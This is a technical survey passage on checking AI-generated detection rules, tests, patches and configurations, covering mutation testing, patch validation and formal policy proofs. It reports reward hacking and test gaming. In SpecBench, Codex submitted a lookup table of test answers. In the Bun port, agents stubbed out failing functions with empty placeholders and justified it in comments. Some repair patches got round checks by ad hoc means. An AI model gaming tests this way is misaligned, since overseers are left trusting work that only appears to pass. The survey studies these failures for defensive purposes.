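These runs tested only three of the 17 rules, so the results do not describe the rest. AdvBench was not an entirely new test, because its prompts had exposed the weakness that the second version was meant to fix. HarmBench is the cleaner test, although it includes requests about subjects, such as chemical synthesis, that the templates were not meant to cover. A person wrote the templates, so the 14% figure does not estimate how well a language model's rules would perform. The result is still a reason not to report a 100% conversion rate as a measure of quality.

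SIGMERGE did better on an easier test. Cai and colleagues wrote 200 variants of their ten attacks, changing the syntax or parameters but not the effect, and ran them in virtual machines. The rules missed 24, or 12%. With about 20 variants per attack, one or two bad rules could account for nearly all the misses, and the overall rate does not show whether they did.

Uetz and colleagues looked for each rule's weak point and evaded 44% of human-written Windows rules. Cai and colleagues did not search for weak points, so their 12% is closer to what a rule would miss through chance differences in how attackers type commands than to what a determined attacker could achieve.

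### Normal traffic

A test for false positives needs a lot of traffic. Suppose a rule flags one harmless request in 10,000. If a tester runs it on 1,000 harmless requests, it has about a 90% chance of flagging none. On a site that receives a million requests a day, the same rule would raise about 100 false alerts daily.

The test also needs harmless events that resemble attacks, which are rare in a random sample. Cai and colleagues wrote 600 harmless commands that looked like the malicious ones, and SIGMERGE's rules flagged 43, or 7.2%. An analyst would see a lower rate because most commands in normal traffic don't resemble attacks. If a network records a million commands a day and 1,000 of them are look-alikes, the rules would raise about 72 false alerts from these, or one for every 14,000 commands recorded.

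Maiorano tested the three chatbot rules on 26 harmless prompts, most chosen because they were easy to confuse with attacks. An early version flagged a request to explain phishing so that the writer could train employees. In OpenSearch, the rules flagged 2 of the 26 prompts, or 7.7%, but with so few prompts the true rate for such material could be from 1% to 25%. The eight web rules flagged none of 50 harmless requests, but these were the rules that could not match anything, and Maiorano says this result doesn't show that they are good rules.

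### The chain of checks at AWS

RuleForge, the AWS generator that wrote the Jira rule, combines most of these checks. It starts from a structured file that describes a vulnerability and gives examples of malicious requests. A language model writes five candidate rules in parallel, each with a slightly different randomness setting, and can revise each one up to five times when a check fails. A candidate must pass a test on made-up requests, a review by an AI judge and, in most cases, a test on real traffic before it reaches a human engineer.

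For the first test, the model writes ten requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and the rule must classify at least eight correctly. Garg and colleagues allow two errors because the model sometimes mislabels its own test requests.

This is a low bar. Take a rule that catches 70% of attacks and never flags a harmless request. It gets the three harmless requests right, so it needs five of the seven malicious ones. If each request is an independent trial, the chance of that is

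P = 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.65

The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Share of attacks the rule catches | Share of harmless requests it flags | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 97% |
| 70% | 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0% | 23% |
| 100% | 50% | 88% |

Generating five candidates raises the chance that a bad rule will pass, as well as a good one. If each candidate catches only half of all attacks, there is a 72% chance that at least one passes before any revision.

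In reality the requests are not independent, because the model bases them on examples in the file it used to write the rule. A rule that fits those examples closely may classify all seven malicious requests correctly and still miss attacks in another form, so the table probably understates a narrow rule's chance of passing.

#### The AI judge

Next, a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) acts as a judge. It reads the rule and the vulnerability description, then estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests described and the probability that it targets something only correlated with the vulnerability. Subtracting each estimate from 1 gives a sensitivity score and a specificity score, respectively. If sensitivity is below 0.5 or specificity is below 0.7, RuleForge sends the judge's reasons back to the generator for another try.

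The lower threshold for sensitivity fits AWS's preference for precision. It also lets a rule pass when the judge estimates an even chance that it will miss some of the attacks in the description. The estimate does not cover attacks that the description leaves out.

Garg and colleagues multiplied the two scores into a single confidence score and tested it on 100 generated rules. They first measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen good rule scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The confidence score reached 0.75, so it ranked the bad rule higher in about one pair in four.

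Their second measure, expected calibration error, compares the scores with how often rules turn out to be good. The tester sorts the rules into groups with similar scores and computes

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share of good rules in g − mean score in g|

Here n_g is the number of rules in group g and N is the total. If the judge gave a group of rules an average score of 0.80 and 63% of them were good, that group's error would be 0.17. The judge's overall error was also 0.17, so its scores were off by 17 percentage points on average. The judge can help sort rules, but a score of 0.9 can't be taken as a 90% chance that the rule works.

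Garg and colleagues counted a rule as good if it passed the test on real traffic, which measures precision, as the next part explains. The AUROC of 0.75 therefore measures how well the judge predicts precision. It does not show whether the judge's sensitivity score is related to missed attacks.

When Garg and colleagues had the generator state its confidence in its own rule, the answer always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not help tell good rules from bad. Asking a model how likely a rule was to have a problem worked better than asking how likely it was to be right, and specific questions modelled on what experts look for worked better than general ones. They also compared the judge model's reasoning with an expert's on nine rules. The two agreed on six, and on the other three the judge was overconfident and missed limitations that the expert had found. Garg and colleagues acknowledge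 that nine rules are too few to support a conclusion, and warn that the judge may rate the rules too highly because it belongs to the same family of models as the generator.

#### Real traffic

RuleForge runs each rule that passes the judge on a random sample of real web traffic, which contains up to five billion records a month. It then counts the internet addresses whose requests match the rule. If there are between 10 and 500, it looks them up in Amazon's records of known attackers, and the rule passes if more than 70% are known to be malicious. Rules that examine the body of a request, which carries a web form's contents, skip this test.

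Suppose attackers at 300 addresses are exploiting a flaw. One rule matches 40 of them and 10 innocent addresses, so 80% of its matches are malicious. Another matches all 300 and the same 10 innocent addresses, which raises the share to 97%. Both rules pass, even though the first misses 260 attackers, because the test does not count missed attackers. The minimum of ten matches rejects rules that can never fire, but it also rejects a correct rule for a flaw that hardly anyone has started to exploit.

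An address's reputation only roughly indicates whether a request is an attack on a particular flaw. Attackers often scan for many flaws from the same address, so a rule that recognised scanning in general could pass the test without detecting attacks on the flaw it was meant for. If an attacker used a new address with no bad reputation, a rule that caught the attack would have it counted as a false alarm.

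The made-up requests and the judge are therefore RuleForge's only automated checks for missed attacks, and both rely on a model reading the same description of the vulnerability.

Garg and colleagues tested what the judge added by generating rules for 50 vulnerabilities twice. In one run, RuleForge accepted or rejected rules using only the made-up requests, and the generator's only feedback was how many requests it had got right. In the other, RuleForge also used the judge's scores and reasons. Both runs produced the same number of good rules, but the run with the judge had 67% fewer false positives, which here seems to mean bad rules that were accepted, and 71% fewer rules that matched no address.

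The fall in rules that match nothing is encouraging, but Garg and colleagues give only percentages, so a 67% fall could mean two such rules instead of six. The second run also added a filter and gave the generator better advice, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

#### Human review

In a separate code review, AWS's security engineers check whether each surviving rule is technically correct, is likely to raise false alerts and would detect the attack. Garg and colleagues report that RuleForge had a 336% productivity advantage over people writing rules by hand in the last four months of 2025, even though AWS capped the number of vulnerabilities.

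Garg and colleagues do not report what share of rules engineers reject after all the automated checks, which would be the most useful figure for anyone hoping to drop the human step. The nearest evidence comes from an experimental version that worked from ordinary descriptions, such as blog posts and database entries, instead of structured files. It wrote rules for eight of ten vulnerabilities, and human evaluators judged four of the eight unsuitable, most often because no rule for web requests could have detected the attack. In those cases the generator should have declined to write a rule, and better test requests would not have solved the problem.

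### Paired tests

RuleForge's designers had plenty of malicious examples but no harmless requests that closely resembled them. A paired test includes both a malicious example and a harmless copy, made by changing only the part that makes the example malicious.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, used such pairs to test a different kind of artifact. Their system writes checkers, which are small programs that search source code for a particular kind of mistake, and it learns each mistake from an old repair to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One repair concerned `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory for a device driver. If no memory is left, the function returns an empty address, and a driver that uses it anyway can crash. In simplified form, the repair added two lines:

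```
  ptr = devm_kzalloc(...);
+ if (!ptr)
+     return -ENOMEM;
  use(ptr);
```

A checker is valid only if it flags the code before the repair and not after. This rules out a checker that never flags anything, or one that flags every use of the function, which appears over 7,000 times in the kernel. The two versions differ only in that the repaired one has a null-pointer check, so a valid checker has to respond to the absence of that check.

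From 61 repairs, KNighter produced 37 checkers that met this condition and also gave a manageable number of reports when run on the whole kernel. An AI agent picked out likely false positives, and KNighter revised the checkers to avoid them. About 35% of the reports were still false positives, so a checker that passes a pair can still be imprecise on millions of lines of other code. The checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 of them, and 16 received CVE numbers.

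These finds show that the checkers recognised more than the examples they came from, but they don't show how many similar bugs the checkers missed. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the patterns narrow. The checker in the example looks only at `devm_kzalloc` because language models could more easily write a correct checker for one function than for every function that can return an empty address.

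A team could test detection rules the same way. For the Jira flaw, the team would send the vulnerable page two requests, one for a file through `../../` and one for an ordinary file. A rule that checked only the page's path would flag both and fail. A rule that checked only for `../../` would pass, so to expose that flaw, the team would also have to send `../../` to a different page. An attacker can also encode `../` as `%2e%2e%2f`, and these requests wouldn't test whether the rule catches that form unless someone thought to add it.

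## Generating test suites, and testing the tests

A language model can write extra test requests like these, as well as tests for patches and configurations. But every test needs an expected result, and testers call the source of that result the test oracle. When one model writes both an artifact and its tests, the model's understanding of the task is the oracle, so any misunderstanding ends up in both.

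Suppose a model writes the code behind the Firefox flaw described earlier and counts 22 optional fields when there can be 23. It sets the limit to 22, then writes a test that sends 22 fields. The test passes, but a twenty-third field still overwrites memory. A hundred more tests based on the same count would also pass. RuleForge's made-up requests carry the same risk.

A model that writes tests by reading finished code may also record a buggy result as the expected one, and the test will then fail when somebody fixes the bug. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), an early survey, traced this danger to how models generate code, which favours the most likely code over the most correct.

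*On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) ran tests written by early models on programs with known defects. On average, 87% of the defects went unnoticed because the tests did not compile. Where tests did run, no test included the triggering input for three-quarters of the missed defects. Newer models write code that compiles far more reliably, but their tests can still omit the input that triggers a defect.

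### Other sources for the expected result

One remedy is to give the test writer the specification but not the artifact. The test writer then can't copy the artifact's mistakes, though a model writing the tests may still misread the specification in the same way as the model that wrote the artifact, a problem that also affects AI reviewers. The specification also has to define the correct result for each test. For example, "Detect path traversal on the footer page" leaves unclear whether a request with a single `../` should raise an alert.

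A property test states a rule that every output must obey, and a program then tries many inputs in search of a violation. For example, a program that unpacks archives should never write a file outside the folder the user chose, whatever file names the archive contains. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for each archive. (Proving such a rule for all inputs at once takes a formal specification, which the next section covers.)

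Incorrect programs may also satisfy a property. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that turns bug reports into property tests, and evaluates it on patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real Python projects, each with the developers' repair and tests. Of 245 incorrect patches, the property tests rejected 105 and let 140 through. In 36 cases the developers' repair went beyond what the report described, so a property drawn from the report alone would probably not have exposed what the patch missed.

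A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. A security patch should leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so the older program can supply the expected results for ordinary inputs. In a benchmark, a program with a known good repair can also supply them. *PatchBench* (2026) uses such a comparison to judge AI agents that repair vulnerabilities. When an agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, its patches for 9.4% of tasks passed every other check but changed the program's results. Without the check on the program's output state, these tasks would have counted as solved. Across all the agents, the figure ranged from 4.7% to 11.3%.

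The fourth source is a known exploit. A tester confirms that the exploit works on the unpatched program, then checks that it fails on the patched one. The exploit can also fail because the program no longer builds or the test machine has run out of time, so *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) counts such runs as inconclusive. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which the exploit must work again after the patch is removed. All 23 of its generated patches passed, but the AI agent that did the work reported those results itself, and nobody reran the exploits independently.

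### Mutation testing on a small rule

Even when every test in a suite passes, the tests may be too weak to catch a fault. Many developers measure a suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) points out that a test can run 90% of a function's lines without checking anything meaningful about the output. Coverage is even less useful for a short detection rule, because a single request can exercise the whole rule.

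Mutation testing measures a suite by its ability to notice faults. The tester makes small deliberate changes to the artifact, one at a time, and counts how many of the altered versions fail at least one test. The Jira rule from the first section has two conditions:

```
path equals /plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig
AND query string contains ../../
```

Suppose the team has two tests. The first sends `../../../../etc/passwd` to the vulnerable page and expects an alert. The second asks the same page for `logo.png` and expects none. The unaltered rule passes both. The tester then alters each condition, and the word that joins them:

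| Alteration to the rule | With two tests | With four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the query condition | caught | caught |
| Change AND to OR | caught | caught |
| Require that the query *not* contain `../../` | caught | caught |
| Remove the path condition | survives | caught |
| Lengthen `../../` to `../../../` | survives | caught |
| Shorten `../../` to `../` | survives | survives |
| Change "path equals" to "path begins with" | survives | survives |
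| Swap the order of the conditions | equivalent | equivalent |

Swapping the conditions leaves the rule's behaviour unchanged, so no test could catch it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

mutation score = altered versions caught / (all altered versions − equivalent ones)

The first two tests score 3 out of 7, or 43%. The surviving mutants show which tests to add. A third test sends `../../` to a different page and expects no alert, which catches the missing path condition. A fourth sends `../../secrets.txt` to the vulnerable page and expects an alert, which catches the lengthened pattern. The score rises to 5 out of 7, or 71%.

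Nobody has yet decided the right answer for the last two survivors. If Jira also serves the vulnerable page when the address ends in a slash, then "path begins with" is the better rule and the original misses attacks. If a single `../` is enough to leave the folder, the shorter pattern is better too. An expert can answer these two specific questions much faster than the general question of whether the rule is good.

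A perfect mutation score would show that the tests detect the alterations made to the rule, but not that the rule works. The alterations all start from the rule as written, and none of them changes the attack, for example by encoding each `../` as `%2e%2e%2f`. To find variants that the rule misses, the tester has to keep the rule fixed and alter the attack, as Uetz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues did with Windows commands.

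Researchers use the same method on tests that judge patches. *DeepDiff* (2026) made one to three small changes to developers' patches, producing 496 faulty patches to test a patch checker. *SWE-ABS* (2026) has a model write plausible but wrong patches that existing tests accept, then write new tests that reject them. A stricter suite can also reject correct patches that differ from the developers' version. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks for both errors by giving each task a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones, which a good suite has to tell apart.

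Tests written by experienced developers have gaps too. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. A patch changed how Django escapes special characters in text and passed every test, because the tests checked only the escaped text. A later step that processes web addresses needed a matching change, but no test covered that step.

### Mutation testing at Meta

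*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes a system, ACH, that uses this method on a large scale. ACH starts from a description of a past privacy fault and prompts a language model (Llama 3.1) to put a similar fault into a class, which is a self-contained unit of code. It then prompts the model to judge whether the altered class behaves differently, and to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. ACH keeps a test only if it compiles, passes every time on the original, and catches a fault that no existing test catches.

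Between October and December 2024, the researchers ran ACH on 10,795 classes from seven of Meta's platforms. It produced 9,095 altered versions that compiled and passed the existing tests. About a quarter were textually identical to the original, and the model classified 4,660 as truly different. ACH produced 571 tests from those 4,660, about one for every eight.

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded almost half. An earlier Meta tool that aimed for coverage caught 2.4% of the altered versions, while ACH caught 15%.

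Equivalent mutants were a problem at first. In some, the model had added only a comment about a bug that wasn't in the code, which could mislead the model that checked for equivalence. In a sample of 381 altered classes, the check had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. When ACH removed added comments and discarded identical copies before the check, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

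Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, but of the tests they scored, they judged only 36% to be related to privacy. WhatsApp's engineers accepted 56% and Messenger's 90%, and Foster and colleagues suggest that differences in team culture may explain the gap. Acceptance is therefore a better measure of whether engineers find a test useful than of whether it guards against the fault it was meant for.

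ACH does not solve the oracle problem. Its prompt states that the existing class is correct, and every test has to pass on that class. The tests can catch faults introduced later, but any fault already present counts as correct behaviour. Assuming that the existing code is correct may be reasonable if it has run for years, but it is a poor assumption for a patch that a model has just written.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

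Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how many of the generated patches that pass the usual checks are wrong. They had three repair systems, each with two language models from 2025, try five times to fix each of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. In 2,952 attempts, the patch stopped the known exploit and passed the project's existing tests. But 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed the tests that the projects' developers had written for their own fixes.

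In PHP, for example, the `range` function lists the values between two endpoints. Some combinations of argument types made PHP treat a number as text and crash. The developers' repair sent mixed arguments to the part of the function that handles numbers. A generated patch instead raised an error unless both arguments were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP's documentation allows the call `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers' new test checks for that list, and the generated patch fails it.

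In this case the patch closed the security hole but broke a feature, so 42.3% is not the share of patches that left a program open to attack. Some of the developers' tests also compare exact error messages and could reject a sound repair that words its message differently. But the researchers also read the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests and counted 172 of them as incorrect because they got round a check by ad hoc means, which brings the share of wrong patches to 48%.

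For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the systems produced patches that passed the basic checks but none that passed the developers' tests. Generating more candidates and keeping whichever one passed would not have helped for these vulnerabilities.

Human reviewers found similar rates of faulty patches in *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which automated systems found and repaired flaws in open-source software. Researchers also gave the flaws to two general repair agents. Manual review found faults in 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code that had passed all the automatic checks, and in 26 of the 57 from the other agent. Some patches capped the number of times a loop could repeat without fixing the mistake that made it endless. Another patch, meant to stop archives from writing outside their folder, also rewrote the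 links inside the archives.

Two of the more accurate competition systems had error rates of 16% and 21%. The more accurate systems tended to test with several exploits, fuzz the patched code (run it on large numbers of semi-random inputs), or have a model review the patch. The researchers did not test these measures separately, so the results do not show which helped.

Fuzzing alone can leave many bad patches in place. In a trial of its AutoPatchBench benchmark, Meta (2025) had security experts examine 44 generated patches that had passed ten minutes of fuzzing, and they accepted five. A differential test against the human repair rejected 32 of the 39 bad patches and none of the good ones, but seven of the 12 patches that passed it were still wrong. The models are old and the patch generator could change only one function, so the error rate is no guide to current systems. The differential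 test also needs a human repair to compare with, which a team facing a new flaw doesn't have.

Wrong patches are less common on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard checks already include the tests that developers added with their repairs. That may partly explain the difference, though the benchmark also covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on an audit of 877 patches that had passed the standard checks. Running all the available developer tests showed that 68 (8%) were wrong. Generated differential tests then found 260 that behaved differently from the developers' repair, including 215 that the fuller developer tests had not flagged. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, sometimes because the intended behavior for an input was not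 specified.

#### Attacking each patch again

P2Patch, a method from Iranmanesh and colleagues, needs no human repair. One AI agent writes an exploit, and a second writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program through the same weakness, and any exploit that works becomes another test the patch must pass. This continues for up to four rounds.

They illustrate the need with a human repair to plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. A file called `../escape.txt` could land outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. This stops the original attack, but the check compares characters, not folders:

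```
/tmp/x/target           the chosen folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    outside it, but begins with the same text
```

The second path passes the check. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a final slash to the folder's path before the comparison. A property test that forbids writing outside the folder checks the right rule, but random file names would almost never include a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the target's.

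For 41 of 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked the original exploit. Its success rate showed no clear decline over rounds one to four, at 41%, 37%, 53% and 50%, though only eight cases reached the fourth round. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper bound on the rate of truly different attacks, because their program did not check whether a new exploit was just an old one re-encoded. The distinction matters little to a defender, since a re-encoded exploit that gets past the patch still works.

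The researchers tested the final patches against exploits that neither agent had seen. For exploits that the official repair stops, the full process raised the average share blocked from 78.1% with a single attempt at a patch to 84.7%, so about 15% still got through. For exploits that the official repair had failed to stop, the share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is small compared with the cost of an expert's time. All these runs used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for both agents.

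### Programs that satisfy the tests without doing the job

So far the wrong artifacts have passed because their tests were weak. A model can also produce something that passes by exploiting the tests themselves. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. They kept back a second set that combined the same features, and measured

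gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

On one task, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

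Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote parts that worked alone but not together, like a database that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. That seems too broad, because the hidden tests are harder, and a program written in good faith but left unfinished would also show a gap. However, someone relying on the visible tests couldn't tell such a program from one written to exploit them.

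The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Detection rules and most patches are far smaller than these programs. Showing the agents more tests shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

Models also differ in how often they take such shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both are older models, and the 0% rate applies only to the shortcuts available in these tasks.

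Teams can make it harder for the generator to game tests by hiding some of them and preventing it from changing the rest. P2Patch restores any exploit file that the patching agent edits or deletes. Hidden tests also become less useful once they have been used to improve the output, as happened when Maiorano used the AdvBench prompts to improve the chatbot rules.

### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool he created for running and building JavaScript programs, into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The older version, 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, could supply the expected results for testing the translation. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days while he supervised. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so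 this is the company's own account of its product.

At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far too many for one person to read. Sumner had the agents translate the code file by file, keeping its structure, so that anyone could compare a new file with the old one. He read many of these pairs, and other copies of Claude reviewed every change. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, with about 60,000 tests and over a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript that Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Willison (2026) says this was crucial in making the port possible.

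When told to get the code to compile, the agents again took a shortcut and replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed long comments justifying such workarounds and told the reviewing agents to reject them. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted.

The new version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, but users have since found 19 regressions, meaning things that had stopped working. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs a command inside a certain kind of check, but the Rust compiler removed the check from the released program, along with a command that updated a list of files. The development build worked correctly, so tests on that build could not have revealed the fault.

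For security, matching an older program has a more basic limit, because the new version can copy the old one's flaws. The agents carried over a mistake in which Bun could write one position past the end of a list, and a separate translation error then let real projects trigger it. Rust limited the damage by stopping the program where the fastest Zig build would have overwritten memory. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer, not the compiler, has to guarantee that some memory operations are valid.

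The suite also checks only the inputs it contains, and an attacker can send others. After accepting the port, Bun's team added continuous fuzzing of all the code that reads files and other structured text. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, though Sumner does not say how many of those bugs came from the port. The team also completed 11 rounds of security review with another Claude-based tool and addressed its findings.

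A security team moving detection rules from one SIEM to another could use the same method, running the old and new rules on the same logs and comparing the alerts. This would expose a wrong field name or a missing condition, but not an attack that both the old and new rules miss.

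## Proving properties of configurations and code

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every possible input, while running a rule on old logs shows only how it handles the events in those logs. The proof covers only properties that someone has stated exactly.

Configurations are well suited to proof because an access policy or a simple firewall compares each request with a finite list of conditions, then allows or denies it. A program can translate the list into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. The security question is usually whether the configuration allows any request that the organisation forbids. The solver can return such a request as a counterexample or prove that none exists.

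### A three-rule firewall

Suppose a company's machines use addresses in the range 10.0.0.0/8, and the guest Wi-Fi uses part of that range, 10.9.0.0/16. Guests should not be able to connect to a certain server at all. A model writes three rules for the server's firewall:

```
1  allow  from 10.0.0.0/8   to port 22
2  deny   from 10.9.0.0/16  to any port
3  allow  from anywhere     to port 443
```

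Port 22 is for remote login, and port 443 is for encrypted web pages. The firewall applies the first rule that matches a connection and refuses the connection if no rule matches.

Write s for the source address and p for the port. The rules' conditions are then:

- R₁: s is in 10.0.0.0/8, and p = 22
- R₂: s is in 10.9.0.0/16
- R₃: p = 443

A connection gets through if it matches rule 1, or if it matches rule 3 and neither of the rules above it. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

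allowed = R₁ ∨ (R₃ ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂)

forbidden = s is in 10.9.0.0/16

The solver looks for an s and a p that make "allowed ∧ forbidden" true. Rule 3 lets a connection through only if its address is outside the guest range, so no forbidden connection can use it. Rule 1 accepts any company address on port 22, and every guest address is also a company address. The solver therefore returns a counterexample such as

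s = 10.9.0.1, p = 22

Rule 2 was meant to block guests, but by then rule 1 has already let them log in. If an engineer moves rule 2 to the top, the formula becomes

allowed = ¬R₂ ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₃)

R₂ is exactly the forbidden condition, so no connection can be both allowed and forbidden. This proves the property for all 65,536 guest addresses and every port.

A test tries one connection at a time. Of the roughly 281 trillion combinations of address and port, only 65,536 expose the original fault, or one in 4.3 billion. Ten million random connections would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. A sensible tester would concentrate on the guest network, but a test from a guest address to port 443 would still pass on the faulty firewall. The tester would have to think of trying port 22, which the solver finds automatically.

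### Policy and network analysers

AWS uses this method on its customers' access policies, as Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain people certain actions on certain resources. Order doesn't matter, and a denial always wins:

allowed = (some allow statement matches) ∧ ¬(some deny statement matches)

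The analyser Zelkova checks whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't. A user can therefore write a limit, such as "downloads only from the university's private network", as a separate policy and have Zelkova check whether the real policy stays within it.

One example is a policy for a university course folder that lets everyone read everything in it, except that students can't read the exam answers. The policy's author was thinking of students and teaching assistants, but "everyone" includes strangers on the internet, who could read the answers and the class roster.

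The difference between two policies for a message queue can be harder to spot. The first accepts a message only if its source equals a named topic. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition, which makes the condition true for a request that names no source, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova correctly marks only the second as open to the world. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle, and a team that counted "unknown" as a pass would lose the guarantee.

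Checking each policy separately can also give a wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an identity called Ace in account 111 that wants to read photos stored in account 222. The storage policy grants access to account 111 but does not mention Ace. A policy inside account 111 passes that access on to Ace, so AWS allows the request. An analysis that required both policies to match Ace would conclude that Ace has no access, and an auditor relying on it would miss a real route to the data.

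Barnett and colleagues modelled how AWS combines policies and tested the model on about 1,500 combinations. The model agreed with AWS's software every time. A separate program written from AWS's public documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS changed the documentation. Proofs about AWS policies depend partly on ordinary tests, which check that the model behaves like the real system.

A packet's path depends on the configuration of every router along it. Batfish, an open-source tool for network engineers, takes all the routers' configurations before anyone installs them, works out how the routers would forward traffic, and checks properties such as "no packet from A reaches B". *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced the tool, notes that watching a healthy network would not reveal mistakes in a backup path, because they appear only after something fails.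 *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish now analyses networks with thousands of devices in minutes.

*Cedar* (2024) describes a policy language, also used at AWS, whose designers kept it simple enough to analyse precisely. Its translation into logic is sound, so the analyser never confirms a false property, and complete, so every counterexample is real. A team that reorganises its policies can prove that the new set grants the same permissions as the old one. This would be useful if a model did the reorganising, because the old policies would serve as the specification and nobody would have to write one.

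### Configurations written by a model

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with verifiers in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, one of the early experiments on generated configurations. GPT-4 translated a router's configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's. Batfish checked the syntax, and a tool called Campion looked for differences in behaviour between the two versions. A short script turned each error into an English prompt, and GPT-4 tried again.

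GPT-4 made serious errors on its own and sometimes reintroduced errors it had already fixed. After about 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, the verifiers found no more errors. In another task, GPT-4 needed 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones to configure a network of seven routers so that internet providers could not send traffic to each other through it. The researchers call the ratio of automatic to human prompts the verifiers' "leverage", which was 10 in the first task and 6 in the second. Each figure comes from a single case, and the measure assumes that a person would otherwise have written every automatic prompt.

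In the seven-router network, one router was supposed to block any route that carried at least one of four tags, each marking a different provider. GPT-4's filter blocked only routes that carried all four. Batfish produced a counterexample, a route with one tag that got through, but GPT-4 couldn't use it to fix the filter. A person had to explain that each tag needed its own rule. Even when a verifier reliably finds a fault, an expert may still have to repair it, although current models are much better at using such feedback.

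The verifiers also checked only routing and forwarding. A translation that left out the router's time servers would have passed.

*LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) addresses the problem that an English request may be unclear about what the configuration should do. A user asks for a new rule in an existing list, GPT-4 writes it, and Batfish proves that the rule meets a specification generated from the same request. The system then shows the user examples of traffic that different versions of the list would treat differently, and the user chooses. In the firewall example, the choice could be whether 10.9.0.1 should be able to reach port 22, which an administrator can decide without reading any rules.

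Configurations can also be checked automatically without proof. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes an AI agent that installs each candidate configuration in a small virtual network, checks which machines can reach each other, and revises it. This needs no accurate model of the router, because real software runs the configuration, but it checks only selected connections.

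### Code with a machine-checked specification

Proving properties of ordinary code is harder because a loop can run any number of times. The programmer first writes a specification in a formal language. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, it could look like this in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
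  ensures  m in nums
  ensures  forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
```

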